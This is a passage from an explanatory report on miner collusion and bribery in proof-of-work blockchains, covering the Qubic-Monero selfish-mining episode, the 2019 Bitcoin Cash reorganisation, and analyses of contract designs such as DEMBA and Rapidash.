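Accepting is a dominant strategy for both pools. If the 27% pool accepts, the 29% pool loses 3.0% by accepting and 9.2% by refusing. If the 27% pool refuses, the 29% pool gains 7.9% by accepting and only 1.5% by refusing. The 27% pool faces the same choice. So both accept and lose money, although both would have gained if both had refused.

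The attack that Sarenche and colleagues propose can have the same effect. Suppose the 30% briber faces seven pools with 10% each and attacks them all equally often. Each time, the target loses 0.80 rewards and the other six pools gain 0.64 between them. Together, the seven lose 0.16 rewards per orphaned block, and the briber gains that amount, because the chain pays out the same total once the difficulty has adjusted. Each pool still takes the bribe when another pool is the target, because its next block would not be protected if it alone refused.

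The seven pools, which together have 70% of the computing power, could escape by agreeing to refuse all bribes. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because each pool could earn an extra bribe by breaking it. But the pools deal with one another every day, and the same few names appear on most blocks. They could refuse to support the blocks of a pool that had taken a bribe, a response that neither model allows.

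### When a coalition has a majority

A coalition with more than half of the computing power doesn't need to win ties or pay for each orphaned block. It can ignore everyone else's blocks and build its own branch in secret until that branch is longer. Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, ask what this costs the coalition compared with honest mining:

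net cost = extra computing costs + honest income given up − income from the coalition's branch

Suppose the coalition has 60% of the computing power. It runs the same machines and still finds 3.6 blocks an hour, so its electricity bill and subsidy don't change. However, its branch gets only those 3.6 blocks an hour instead of the network's usual six. If blocks were already full, more payments now compete for each place, and the coalition can choose the ones with the highest fees. It earns more per block than it would by mining honestly, so its net cost is below zero even if it doesn't use the attack to reverse a payment or censor anyone. If blocks had spare room, the fees don't rise and the net cost is zero.

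On Bitcoin, the coalition would gain little at current fees. Unless users offer higher fees, it can at most collect in 3.6 blocks the fees that six blocks would have contained. That would raise its income per block by about $770, or 0.4% of the block reward, and a 0.4% fall in the price of bitcoin would wipe out the gain. Gans and Halaburda deliberately exclude such price changes from their calculation and conclude that whatever deters a majority attack must come from outside the protocol.

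The members gain far more if they keep going until the difficulty adjusts. After a full period at the lower speed, their income rises by about two thirds, the same gain as in Yeo and Zhang's scheme for shutting out other miners.

A miner without a majority of the computing power can rent enough to get one. If it has 20%, it can offer miners with another 40% slightly more than they would earn honestly, and the higher fees on the secret branch cover this premium if it is small enough. Gans and Halaburda therefore argue that any miner could carry out a majority attack at a negative net cost. Their result assumes that the other miners demand almost nothing extra, although those miners may own machines and coins that would lose value after an attack.

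An attacker that brings all its computing power from outside is in a weaker position. It needs more power than the whole existing network, and it had no mining income before the attack. If its costs are no lower than those of existing miners, its net cost is positive, because its extra blocks must be filled with lower-fee payments.

New miners can also make the attack costly for a coalition of insiders. When the coalition withdraws to its secret branch, blocks on the public branch arrive more slowly and their fees rise, which makes mining there more attractive. If enough equally efficient miners join, the public branch regains its former computing power. The coalition then has to add machines to stay ahead, and its net cost becomes positive. It can avoid this by finishing the attack before the newcomers arrive. If the newcomers have higher costs than the existing miners, fewer join, and the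 coalition's net cost can stay below zero for longer.

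## Have miners been paid to collude in practice?

In 2025, a group called Qubic paid Monero miners for their computing power and used it to orphan other miners' blocks. In 2019, two large Bitcoin Cash pools replaced another miner's blocks without any visible payment. Neither case involved an HTLC. Two economists have argued that Bitcoin's pools keep blocks partly empty to push up fees, but much of their evidence has simpler explanations.

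### How Qubic recruited Monero miners

Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Its mining puzzle suits ordinary computers, so people can easily switch their machines to it from other work. Qubic is a smaller blockchain project founded by Sergey Ivancheglo. It paid members of its mining pool in its own token, QUBIC, to mine Monero coins (XMR) for it.

Digital Money Box's *Qubic Just Mined Monero And Redefined What Proof of Work Can Be*, a repost of Qubic's own text, put miners' profit at $14.20 for one week and called QUBIC the most profitable coin to mine. Qubic sold the Monero and controlled the supply of the QUBIC token, so it could pay miners more than their Monero was worth as long as traders kept the token's price up. The token's price rose by more than 70% in two weeks that summer, according to DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic's thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt*.

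ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report* summarises Qubic's figures from August. Miners and the validators who run Qubic's own network received tokens worth about $200,000. Qubic also destroyed tokens worth about $55,000, which made the rest scarcer. The summary lists these sums alongside a two-hour burst of mining, but they probably cover about a week, because Qubic's reported Monero income was 750 XMR and all the Monero blocks mined in two hours pay only about 36 XMR.

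Qubic's share of Monero's computing power rose from about 2% in May 2025 to as much as 40% in July. By late July it had fallen to between 10% and 15%. An analyst quoted by DL News attributed the drop to a coordinated boycott. Ivancheglo still planned to control 51% of Monero's computing power from 2 to 31 August and reject blocks from other pools. The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* reports that he called this an "economic demo" and said Qubic would stop publishing its computing power.

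### Did Qubic have a majority?

On 12 August, Qubic announced that it had reached 51% and reorganised the chain, according to The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic’s Role*. In a reorganisation, nodes replace recent blocks with a longer branch. Qubic reported a six-block reorganisation, 60 orphaned blocks and a two-hour period in which it mined 80% of all blocks.

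The Qubic community then paid Deshe, one of its harshest critics, to examine the data. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe found that 250 of the 699 blocks (36%) added between noon on 11 August and noon on 12 August paid Qubic's wallet. Deshe concluded that Qubic had at least 28% of the computing power and that a majority was implausible.

The 28% figure takes selfish mining into account and assumes that nearly all other miners build on the selfish pool's block in a tie. If none do, a selfish miner needs about 35% of the computing power to get 36% of the blocks that stay in the chain.

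Finding most of the blocks in an hour doesn't prove that a miner has most of the computing power. A miner with a steady 35% of the power has about a 3% chance of finding more than half of any 30 consecutive blocks, roughly an hour's worth on Monero. Over a whole day, it has about an even chance of at least one such hour. But if Qubic did account for 80% of the blocks over two hours, luck can't explain it. Qubic must have briefly had far more computing power than its daily average, orphaned many of its rivals' blocks, or both.

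Suhyeon Lee and Hyeongyeong Kim found in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, revised in February 2026, that Qubic's share of Monero mining approached or slightly exceeded 50% in several six-hour periods but never reached 51% over a day or a week. Qubic could therefore have had a majority for a few hours, but it didn't have the lasting control its announcement suggested.

Qubic caused deeper reorganisations later that month, even without a lasting majority. Protos' *Qubic continues to wreak havoc on Monero with multiple reorgs* describes several that replaced nine blocks while Qubic had about 32% of the computing power. Monero users normally treat a payment as final after ten blocks. Ivancheglo effectively confirmed that Qubic was deliberately keeping its reorganisations below that limit to avoid double-spending, so users were relying on Qubic's restraint.

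### Selfish mining cost Qubic blocks

Monero blocks don't record which pool found them. Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks by a distinctive pattern in their coinbase transactions, which they checked against keys that Qubic published after each week of mining. They combined records from Monero nodes, the jobs Qubic sent to its miners, and data that Monero users had captured from Qubic's network.

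They then looked for periods of four hours or more with at least two orphaned blocks an hour, and found ten. The table uses their block counts. The last row is an estimate based on Qubic's share of all blocks found.

| | Ten periods of likely selfish mining | Whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Qubic's share of all blocks found | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| Qubic's share of blocks that stayed in the chain | 25.9% | 21.2% |
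| Qubic's blocks that others orphaned | 1,028 of 4,389 (23%) | 1,129 of 13,000 (9%) |
| Other miners' blocks orphaned | About 15% | About 4% |

Qubic lost a larger fraction of its own blocks than its rivals did, so its share of the rewards fell. The reward shares Lee and Kim report, 25.3% and 21.1%, are slightly lower than their block counts imply, but both sets of figures show a loss. Qubic did better than it would have by mining honestly in a few of the ten periods, though the paper's text and table list different ones.

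Orphan rates in these ten periods are high partly because of how Lee and Kim selected the periods, but the difference from the rest of the study is large. About 17% of all blocks were orphaned during the ten periods, compared with roughly 0.5% at other times.

Theory predicts a loss of about this size. Other miners almost never supported Qubic's blocks in a tie, probably because those blocks reached them late. Without that support, a miner with 28% of the computing power should earn 25.5% of the rewards from classic selfish mining, and 17.8% from a more cautious version that Qubic sometimes seems to have used.

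Lee and Kim show that a miner can avoid this loss by mining selfishly only when its share is unusually high, but the gain may be tiny. Suppose a miner has 20% of the computing power 90% of the time and 40% the rest of the time, an average of 22%. If nobody supports it in ties and it mines selfishly only at 40%, their formula gives it 22.06% of the rewards.

Qubic may not have cared much about the lost coins. Over the ten periods, it earned about 270 fewer blocks than its computing power would normally have earned. The missing blocks were worth about 160 XMR, or less than $50,000 at around $300 per XMR. Qubic put its market value at $300 million in a press release, so even a 1% rise in its token's price from the publicity would have been worth far more to its holders. Critics told DL News that the campaign was a publicity stunt. Ivancheglo said he wanted to warn people about the danger of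 a hostile takeover.

### Buying computing power instead of bribing miners

Qubic's members sold their computing power to a pool whose operator decided when to withhold blocks, so they didn't have to choose between mining an honest block and taking a bribe. Under a bribery contract, miners keep control of their own blocks and make that choice themselves.

Buying computing power makes recruitment easier. A member needs no deposit and doesn't have to trust that enough other miners will join an attack, because it gets paid for its work even if selfish mining loses money. Its main risk is that the token will lose value before the member can sell it. The scheme is closer to renting a majority, as Gans and Halaburda describe, than to Awathare's bribery contract.

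Most of Qubic's members may have joined only for the highest pay. Qubic had announced its plans, so they could have known what it was doing with their machines, but joining the pool doesn't prove that they supported it. Not all of them were already mining Monero when they joined. Deshe estimated from changes in the mining difficulty that Qubic had increased Monero's total computing power by about 5%.

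Public recruitment also made it hard to keep blocks secret. According to Lee and Kim, Monero users connected to Qubic's network, reconstructed some of its hidden blocks and tried to publish them first. Qubic encrypted its messages, and when its opponents broke the encryption, it began withholding some transactions from the data it shared until it published the block. Lee and Kim treat this account as anecdotal because much of it comes from private conversations.

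### Bitcoin Cash in 2019

Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in 2017, and users sometimes sent its coins by mistake to a type of address that worked only on Bitcoin. Bitcoin Cash Node's *2019-MAY-15 Segwit Recovery Specification* (2019) explains that spending these coins required no signature, so any miner could take them. Ordinary users couldn't, because nodes would not relay transactions that spent them. Some miners helped the intended recipients recover their coins, and others kept the coins.

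Bitcoin Cash mining pools have confiscated coins in practice, though a mistake made this possible rather than an HTLC. An upgrade in November 2018 accidentally made the coins unspendable, and another on 15 May 2019 made them spendable again. An unknown miner then tried to claim some. According to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Cash Miners Undo Attacker's Transactions With '51% Attack'*, the pools BTC.com and BTC.top reversed this miner's transactions and spent the same coins in transactions of their own.

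The Block's *Bitcoin Cash experienced a 2-block reorganization following its scheduled hard fork* reports that the reorganization removed two blocks from the chain. The dispute concerned 25 transactions worth 3,392 Bitcoin Cash coins (BCH), about $1.3 million. The subsidy for two blocks was 25 BCH, so the disputed coins were worth about 136 times the rewards normally at stake when two blocks are contested.

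CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin Cash reportedly suffered a 51% attack, transactions reversed* quotes the journalist Aaron van Wirdum saying that the pools apparently wanted to return the coins to their owners. BitMEX Research, quoted by The Informer Post, was more cautious. It thought that developers and miners had planned to recover the coins, and that a separate software bug, which left blocks nearly empty after the upgrade, may have disrupted the plan. The pools may then have coordinated the reorganisation to recover the coins after all, in which case the only victim may have been the original "thief".

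The two pools were well known and shared a goal, so they needed bribes or escrow less than many miners who didn't know each other would have. BTC.top alone had more than half of the network's computing power at one point, and the two pools together still had 44% when CoinDesk reported on them. The public accounts mention no side payments, but one operator could easily have paid the other privately.

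The episode also casts doubt on the assumption in Awathare's model that no fork follows when a miner seizes the deposit. Here, other miners orphaned the block of the miner who had taken the coins. Large pools might do the same to a miner who seized an HTLC deposit, either to protect the deposit's owners or to take it themselves. Some users praised the pools for undoing a theft, while others saw proof that Bitcoin Cash was too centralised.

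The Bitcoin Street Journal reports that users had lost up to 18,000 BCH by sending them to such addresses. Known pools recovered about half and returned them to their owners, but an unknown miner took nearly 9,000 BCH.

### Do pools keep blocks partly empty?

Miners could also collude by including fewer transactions in their blocks. If miners compete and transactions are waiting, each miner should fill its block, taking the best-paying transactions first. *Miner Collusion and the Bitcoin Protocol* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022) compared this prediction with 685 million Bitcoin transactions and mempool records. *Market Power and the Bitcoin Protocol* (Lehar and Parlour, 2025) extended the data to 900 million transactions, up to September 2023.

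To illustrate their theory, suppose each block has room for three payments and three new users arrive before each block. One would pay up to 4 for immediate service, one up to 2 even with a one-block delay, and one up to 1 with a two-block delay. All three can offer almost nothing if miners fill every block, but if miners make low bidders wait, the users in a hurry have to bid more. Each user then offers close to the most they would pay, and fees rise to nearly 7 per block.

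A small miner has little reason to hold payments back, because others will probably process them in the next block. In an early presentation of *Miner Collusion and the BitCoin Protocol*, Lehar and Parlour suggested that pools could sustain collusion by all returning to full blocks if one pool stopped holding payments back. The 2025 version doesn't rely on this threat. In it, a pool that finds many of the blocks loses future income by filling them, because users learn that they can offer lower fees.

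Lehar and Parlour found no day on which every block was full. In their 2022 study, miners could have filled 93% of the partly empty blocks with waiting payments. By leaving the space empty, they gave up at most $122 million in fees over nearly five years. Miners also seemed to process payments with low fees while payments with higher fees waited. Blocks were emptier, and fees varied more, when a few pools did more of the mining. Lehar and Parlour estimate that users overpaid by about $300 million a year.

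Much of this may come from how they measured it. They call a block full if it has room for at most 2,000 more weight units, out of a maximum of 4 million. Participants in the forum thread *Lehar / Parlour Paper* point out that Bitcoin's standard software reserves 8,000 units for the coinbase transaction, which usually needs far fewer. In a sample of recent blocks, most had between 6,000 and 7,000 units to spare, so they would not count as full even though their miners were trying to fill them.

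Blocks also had little spare room when demand was high. In April 2021, the busiest month in the 2022 study, miners could have added about 3,000 typical payments a day, which would have taken up less than 0.5% of the space in a day's blocks. The software's reserve accounts for about a third of this spare room, and one empty block every two days would account for the rest.

Empty blocks have an innocent explanation too. A pool can start work on one as soon as it receives a new block, before it has worked out which transactions are still waiting. One participant in the thread found 278 empty blocks among 100,000 from 2023 to 2025, most of them within a minute of the previous block and none more than ten minutes after it. Among 100,000 blocks from 2015 to 2017, 2,523 were empty, and 99 of those came at least ten minutes after the previous block. Slow software can't easily explain those 99, but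 another possibility raised in the thread is a hidden hardware shortcut that the manufacturer Bitmain may have used at the time.

The test for low-fee transactions included ahead of higher-fee ones has two problems. As written, it compares total fees, but a miner with limited space should compare fees per unit of size. A transaction offering $5 is a worse choice than one offering $1 if it takes up ten times as much space. The second problem is that users can pay a pool privately to speed up a transaction. The blockchain then shows only the original low fee, so the miner appears to have ignored better offers.

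Decentralized Thoughts (2025) suggests that miners have a reason to make smaller blocks even without collusion, because large blocks take longer to spread and a rival's block is more likely to orphan them. This matters less on Bitcoin today, since if filling a block delayed it by one second, the extra risk would cost at most about 0.005 BTC, compared with average fees of about 0.019 BTC.

The link with concentration is harder to dismiss, because the software's reserve doesn't depend on the size of the pools. Lehar and Parlour also found that users in a hurry paid more after a coal mine disaster in Xinjiang forced Bitcoin miners there to shut down, which increased the remaining pools' shares. But the shutdown would also have made blocks arrive more slowly until the difficulty adjusted, and scarcer block space raises fees even when miners compete.

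Lehar and Parlour found that pools that filled their blocks were more likely to have them orphaned, and suggest that pools may punish those that don't collude. According to the forum thread, this test used only 57 orphaned blocks from 2016 to 2019, while a public archive has 290 from roughly the same period. The test also compared each orphaned block with the surrounding 8,000 blocks. The paper describes this window as about four days, but at ten minutes per block it is nearly two months.

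The estimate of excess fees is also uncertain. In their early presentation, Lehar and Parlour counted everything above the lowest tenth of fees in each block as excess. This came to $558 million out of $845 million in total fees, but users would bid different amounts for scarce space even if no miner held any back. Pools can't be collecting an extra $300 million a year now, because all of Bitcoin's fees together come to about $60 million a year at the level of late November 2026.

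### What public data can and can't reveal

Different kinds of collusion leave different traces:

| Conduct | Possible public evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaning rivals' blocks | More orphaned blocks, especially from particular pools | Slow connections or software faults |
| Censoring a payment | A well-paying transaction that waits through several blocks | The transaction never reached the pools |
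| Seizing a deposit | A transaction that reveals both secrets and pays a miner | The miner acted alone |
| Bribing through a contract | The contract's rules and payments | Few, if the contract names the act it pays for |
| Bribing privately | None on the blockchain | |

Orphaned blocks are among the easier signs to spot, but records of them are incomplete. In captured network traffic, Lee and Kim found 22 Qubic blocks that neither their own node nor any public node had recorded. Observers can also misread what they do see. BitMEX Research at first took the Bitcoin Cash reorganisation for an ordinary delay in spreading blocks, and changed its view only after examining the transactions that had disappeared.

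Censorship is harder to detect, because the blockchain doesn't record how long a payment waited or who knew about it. Suppose a block has a 1% chance of leaving out a claim with a high fee for innocent reasons, such as the block being empty. If each omission is independent, four blocks in a row would leave the claim out once in 100 million cases. But a single cause, such as a faulty connection, could keep the claim from every pool at once. To rule this out, an investigator would need records from many nodes, and preferably from the pools themselves.

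Bribery involving HTLCs is even harder to detect. Payment channels settle most HTLCs off the blockchain, so the public record contains only a small part of them. If miners did seize a deposit, the transaction could show who took it and which secrets they used. It wouldn't show whether other miners left out the claim because they were bribed, because they hoped to win the deposit themselves, or because they never received the claim.

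A bribery contract on another blockchain would be strong evidence, especially if its payments matched the blocks that left out the claim. Two pool operators who know each other could instead use a bank transfer or adjust the price of some other deal. Proof would then have to come from their accounts, their messages or someone involved. The lack of a public trace is therefore only weak evidence that no private bribes have occurred. It is stronger evidence against large-scale attacks on rivals' blocks, since a campaign that orphaned 17% of Bitcoin's blocks, as one did to Monero's, would be hard to hide.

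## What would prevent miners from bribing one another, and at what cost?

A defence against bribery can reduce what miners stand to gain, make their promises to each other less reliable, or change the rules of the chain. The two parties to a payment contract can do the first two themselves, usually by locking up more money, but changing the rules requires the whole network's agreement. No proposal so far prevents every scheme, and the one designed specifically to stop miners bribing each other has its own weakness.

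### DEMBA leaves miners nothing to seize

Awathare's replacement for He-HTLC is DEMBA, a contract in which no secret lets a miner take tokens. If He-HTLC were changed only by removing the miners' ability to take tokens, Bob could again bribe them to ignore Alice's claim and then take his refund. DEMBA therefore lets Alice destroy the payment if Bob cheats.

Bob puts the 1,000-token payment in one contract, and he and Alice each put collateral in a separate contract. Awathare doesn't fix the collateral amounts, so this example uses 400 tokens each. Bob has one secret. Alice has two, one for claiming the payment and one for giving it up.

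In the first phase, both withdraw their collateral by publishing secrets. In the second, the payment contract checks which secrets are on the chain:

| What Alice has published | When | Where the payment goes |
|---|---|---|
| Her claim secret | Before the deadline | To Alice |
| Her concession secret | After the deadline | Back to Bob |
| Both | After the deadline | Nowhere: the contract destroys it |

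The first two outcomes also require Bob's secret. If he publishes it after the deadline, he loses part of his collateral, so he can't profit by stalling.

DEMBA makes late transactions cost their senders more and pay miners less, and destroys the difference. A miner who delays Alice's claim therefore gets a smaller fee later and has no deposit to wait for. A miner with 25% of the computing power could expect 100 tokens from a successful attack under He-HTLC but nothing under DEMBA, so even a 1-token fee is worth taking, and miners have no prize from which to bribe each other.

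This is harder to build on Bitcoin because one contract can't check which secret someone used in another contract. Alice and Bob instead prepare a separate final transaction for each outcome. Each transaction spends an output of the matching collateral withdrawal, so it becomes valid only after that withdrawal. Bob must collect Alice's signatures on all of these transactions before he locks up the payment.

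### What DEMBA costs to use

Alice needs two transactions under DEMBA and only one under He-HTLC. Awathare found that her claim under DEMBA costs 17% more than under He-HTLC on Bitcoin and 7% more on Ethereum. It costs 42% less than under MAD-HTLC on Bitcoin and 38% less on Ethereum.

The figures for Bob's refund are harder to interpret. The reported savings on Bitcoin are 42% compared with He-HTLC and 150% compared with MAD-HTLC, but no cost can fall by 150%. The second figure probably means that MAD-HTLC's refund costs 150% more than DEMBA's, which would be a saving of 60%. Even then, the two percentages don't match the transaction sizes. DEMBA's refund transaction is 294 bytes smaller than MAD-HTLC's and 48 bytes smaller than He-HTLC's. If 294 bytes is 150% of the size of DEMBA's transaction, 48 bytes is about 24%, not 42%. On Ethereum, the reported savings are 23% and 71%, measured on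 versions of the three contracts that don't check signatures.

Awathare also timed the contracts on a private network of 50 virtual machines, set up to match the computing power, locations and connection delays of Ethereum's 50 largest miners when it used proof of work. Blocks arrived every 15 seconds in the Ethereum setting and every ten minutes in the Bitcoin setting. Over five runs, the size of the payment made almost no difference to how long DEMBA took. He-HTLC's refunds took longer for larger payments, which require either a longer wait or more collateral. The test measured only speed, so it can't show whether DEMBA deters bribery.

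### Would Alice burn the payment?

Bob can still bribe miners to keep Alice's claim out until the deadline. Awathare expects her to respond by publishing both secrets, which destroys the 1,000 tokens and leaves Bob worse off than if he had been honest. But Alice then pays the highest of the three fees and loses part of her collateral, while conceding would cost her only a slightly higher fee than claiming on time.

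Suppose the deduction is 20 tokens and the fees are 1 token for claiming, 2 for conceding and 3 for burning. Bob pays 11 tokens for the bribes and the bribery contract, as he would under a plain HTLC with a four-block window. Leaving out the fee for the final transaction, they end up with:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1,399 | 399 |
| Bob bribes miners and Alice concedes | 398 | 1,388 |
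| Bob bribes miners and Alice burns the payment | 377 | 388 |

Once the deadline has passed, Alice gets 21 more tokens by conceding. If she cares only about money, she will let Bob have his refund, and Bob can predict this. Bribery costs him 11 tokens and brings in 1,000 if she concedes, so it is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of that is more than 1.1%.

The proof that DEMBA is safe shows that Alice does best by claiming on time, and then that Bob can't gain by colluding with a miner because Alice decides whether Bob gets the payment back. But it doesn't cover which decision would be best for Alice after miners have censored her claim.

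Removing the deduction wouldn't solve the problem. Awathare included it to stop Alice from burning a payment she never tried to claim. The blockchain doesn't record whether her claim was ever in the mempool, so any rule that made burning cheap for an honest Alice would make it just as cheap for a spiteful one.

Some users could still make the threat believable. A business that receives thousands of payments might be willing to lose 21 tokens to show that it always burns them when censored, but a person making a single payment doesn't have that reason to follow through. Wallet software could also publish both secrets automatically, though Bob would have to know that Alice was using it and wouldn't override it.

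Bob can make conceding even more attractive by offering Alice, say, 50 of the 1,000 tokens. Awathare considers only three pairs of colluders (Alice and Bob, Alice and a miner, and Bob and a miner), not larger groups such as Bob and several miners. Awathare excludes the first pair because they are on opposite sides of the payment, but after the deadline both would gain from Bob's offer.

DEMBA may have a better deterrent than the one Awathare emphasises. Most of the paper treats Alice's claim as expired after the deadline, but the formula for miners' late fees implies that they can still include it. If they can, Alice should wait rather than concede or burn the payment, because Bob has to keep paying bribes for a refund that he can't get without her. Bitcoin would probably work this way, because its scripts can set the earliest time for spending coins but not the latest. The rule that shrinks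 the miners' fee over time would then hurt Alice by making her claim cheaper to censor.

### An honest Bob depends on Alice

Under DEMBA, Bob needs Alice's concession secret to get his 1,000 tokens back. If she loses her phone and never returns, his tokens stay locked forever, along with her 400. A plain HTLC would refund him after the deadline without her help.

Alice could also use this to blackmail Bob by refusing to concede unless he paid her 300 tokens. Carrying out the threat would cost her 398 tokens, but it would cost Bob 1,000, and she could hold out for a while without losing her collateral. Awathare assumes that she always withdraws her collateral in one of the three ways in the table. DEMBA removes the miners' prize by giving Alice much more power over Bob.

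### Ponyta and Rapidash

Ponyta, a 2022 design by Chung, Masserova and other researchers, keeps a route that anyone with both secrets can use, but destroys most of the money when someone uses it. According to Awathare, Alice must deposit more than the value of the payment, and Bob must deposit the payment plus more than twice its value. For a payment of 1,000 tokens, they would tie up over 4,000 in total. Anyone who presents both secrets gets 1,000, and the contract burns the rest.

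Its successor, *Rapidash* (Chung, Masserova and colleagues, 2025), needs much less. It describes a payment contract in which only Bob posts collateral. As in He-HTLC, he has to reveal his secret when he requests a refund and then wait several blocks. If anyone presents both secrets during the wait, that person gets a small reward, ε, and the contract destroys the rest. In He-HTLC, the reward is Bob's entire collateral.

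The wait has to be long enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose Alice has already published her secret, and Bob colludes with miners who have a combined share γ of the computing power. They get the refund only if they find every block during the wait, which has probability γ^T for a wait of T blocks. If they succeed, they gain the payment, P. If they fail, another miner triggers the burn and they lose Bob's collateral, C. Honesty is at least as good if

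γ^T ≤ C ÷ (C + P)

For a payment of 1,000 tokens, this gives the following waits:

| Colluding miners' hash share | With 400 tokens of collateral | With 1,000 tokens of collateral |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 2 blocks | 1 block |
| 90% | 12 blocks | 7 blocks |
| 99% | 125 blocks | 69 blocks |

The reward ε must also be smaller than both the payment and the collateral. The printed theorem reverses the collateral condition, but the proof uses the correct one. Chung and colleagues estimate that, against a coalition with 90% of the mining power and with collateral equal to the payment, He-HTLC would need a wait of 11 blocks instead of seven.

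Locking up collateral for a day costs Bob very little interest but is more of a burden for a business that forwards many payments at once. If the business had to match its pending payments with an equal amount of collateral, it could handle only about half as many with the same funds.

Chung and colleagues measured the cost on an Ethereum test network in gas, Ethereum's unit for computation:

| | Plain HTLC | MAD-HTLC | He-HTLC | Rapidash |
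|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful payment | 35,851 | 102,505 | 72,723 | 73,246 |
| Bob's refund | 34,932 | 104,611 | 123,337 | 123,543 |

Rapidash costs almost the same as He-HTLC, and both cost about twice as much as a plain HTLC when the payment goes through. He-HTLC's refund costs more than MAD-HTLC's in these tests, but Awathare found the reverse. The savings reported for DEMBA may therefore depend heavily on how each team wrote and measured the contracts.

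### Which coalitions do the proofs cover?

The proofs for Rapidash show that a coalition of miners can't gain by cheating, whether they collude with Alice, with Bob or only with each other, even if they sign legally binding agreements outside the blockchain. This holds if everyone else follows the rules and the coalition's share of computing power stays below a limit that the users choose in advance, which must be less than 100%. The proofs don't cover attacks on the chain itself, so miners might still profit by orphaning the block that contains Alice's claim.

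For a coalition of miners alone, the proof assumes that Bob keeps his secret, as it does for He-HTLC. If his wallet revealed the secret too early, miners who had censored Alice could still seize funds, but only ε instead of 400 tokens.

### Rewarding a miner who refuses

If Bob recruits every miner, the coalition is certain to find all the blocks during the wait, and he gets both his refund and Alice's secret. No proof rules this out, but Chung and colleagues argue that such a coalition may break up because ε can tempt a small miner to leave.

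If a miner with 1% of the computing power joins the coalition, its proportional share of the 1,000 tokens is at most 10. If it refuses and the wait is 12 blocks, it has an 11% chance of finding at least one of them, triggering the burn and collecting ε. Refusing is therefore better if ε is more than about 88 tokens, and Bob can't keep everyone in the coalition. With a wait of 125 blocks, an ε of about 14 tokens is enough.

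This argument assumes that small miners get no more than their proportional share and that the coalition can't tell whether everybody has joined. A briber who recognised a reluctant miner might offer it more. Still, this defence makes Bob's promise less reliable without requiring anyone to identify or punish the miners who take bribes.

However, a reward that breaks up Bob's coalition also gives miners a reason to attack a careless Bob. Chung and colleagues, who didn't have Awathare's attack in mind, suggest setting ε slightly below the value of the payment. With 1,000 tokens at stake, miners could then seize nearly 1,000 if Bob revealed his secret by mistake, compared with 400 in the He-HTLC example. A long wait with a small ε seems safer against both dangers, as long as Bob can do without his money for most of a day if Alice disappears.

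### Swaps between two blockchains

Awathare leaves open whether DEMBA can protect a swap between two blockchains, where the tokens' relative prices may also change before the swap is complete. Using a secure contract on each chain isn't necessarily enough. Chung and colleagues show that even two Rapidash contracts can fail when combined:

1. Alice and Bob lock up their coins, but Alice doesn't reveal her secret. She waits and takes a refund on her own chain.
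2. Bob now asks for his refund on the other chain. Alice pays miners to delay it.
3. Alice reveals her secret and takes Bob's coins. The secret is now useless to Bob, because her contract is already empty.

Their swap protocol adds another secret, which Bob reveals only after both deposits are in place. Alice must then complete the swap promptly, or Bob publishes his refund secret. If she then asks for her refund, anyone can combine the two secrets to burn most of her deposit. If the deposits arrive too late, Bob helps Alice get her refund before he publishes anything that could be used against her.

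This protects each of them if the other disappears, which DEMBA doesn't do even on one chain. But both now need collateral, and Bob needs it on both chains. If each is trading coins worth 1,000 tokens and posts equal collateral, they lock up 4,000 tokens in total, plus a smaller deposit from Bob on Alice's chain that must exceed the burn reward there. Setting up the two contracts on Ethereum takes about 2.6 million gas, far more than completing the swap. Chung and colleagues don't know whether a secure swap is possible if each person posts collateral on at most one chain.

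Their proofs also assume that nobody outside the swap wants it to fail. If a competitor would pay Alice 5,000 tokens to ruin Bob's trade, losing 1,000 tokens of collateral wouldn't stop her. *Fairness in the Wild* (Chung, Masserova and colleagues, 2025) presents a later protocol that protects an honest participant against such payments up to a limit. The protocol keeps the earlier guarantees when there are no outside payments and also works on Bitcoin.

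*4-Swap* (2025) aims for a faster swap. It needs only four transactions and combines the traded coins with premiums on both chains. The design is meant to resist bribery and "griefing", in which one person ties up the other's coins and then abandons the swap. The paper's game-theoretic analysis finds that following the protocol is a stable equilibrium.

### Counting orphaned blocks

None of these contracts stops a pool from bribing others to orphan a rival's block. That scheme is profitable because Bitcoin's difficulty falls when miners lose blocks. Several researchers have therefore proposed counting the orphaned blocks too. In a simple version, the rule would be

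new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ actual time) × (2,016 + reported orphans) ÷ 2,016

The 30% pool described earlier spent $5.3 million on bribes to orphan 200 blocks, then profited from the lower difficulty. If miners reported all 200 orphans, the difficulty would stay the same and the pool would never get that money back. Sarenche and colleagues conclude that a rule of this kind makes both their bribery attack and selfish mining unprofitable.

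This protection would cost honest miners money. While the attack lasted, blocks would arrive every 11 minutes instead of every 10, and the network would issue about 409 BTC a day instead of 450. The victims would lose their blocks, and the difficulty would no longer fall to make up for part of the loss. A pool could still drive out small rivals, at a cost of 0.14 block rewards per block destroyed in the earlier example, but it would have to treat the bribes as an expense.

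The rule also needs someone to report the orphaned blocks. Nodes don't all see the same ones, but they must all calculate the same difficulty, so the evidence has to be in the chain. The evidence is hard to fake, because an orphaned block takes as much work to produce as any other. But each report raises the next difficulty, which lowers every miner's income, including the reporting miner's. A miner with 10% of the computing power would give up about a tenth of a block reward, or nearly $19,000, for each orphan it reported.

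Sarenche and colleagues note that these proposals rely on an honest minority. A small minority might be enough, since a miner with 0.1% of the mining power would lose only about $190 per report and each orphan has to be reported only once. A briber could respond by paying others to orphan the blocks that contain reports, although this would create more orphans to report.

Some attacks leave nothing for the new rule to count. The distraction attack, which draws miners away to an easier puzzle, is indistinguishable on the network from miners switching off their machines. The rule also wouldn't protect Alice if miners merely left out her claim, because that doesn't orphan any blocks.

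Under other proposals, nodes favour blocks that arrive on time, so that a selfish miner can't release old ones. Sarenche and colleagues doubt that this works against bribery, because miners who care only about profit will extend whichever branch pays more.

### Paying for work that rivals can't orphan

A more radical change would reduce the harm to a miner whose block is orphaned. Fruitchain, a design from 2017, pays miners mainly for "fruits", which are solutions to a second puzzle. Miners record fruits in blocks, and if a block is orphaned, other miners can put its fruits in a later block.

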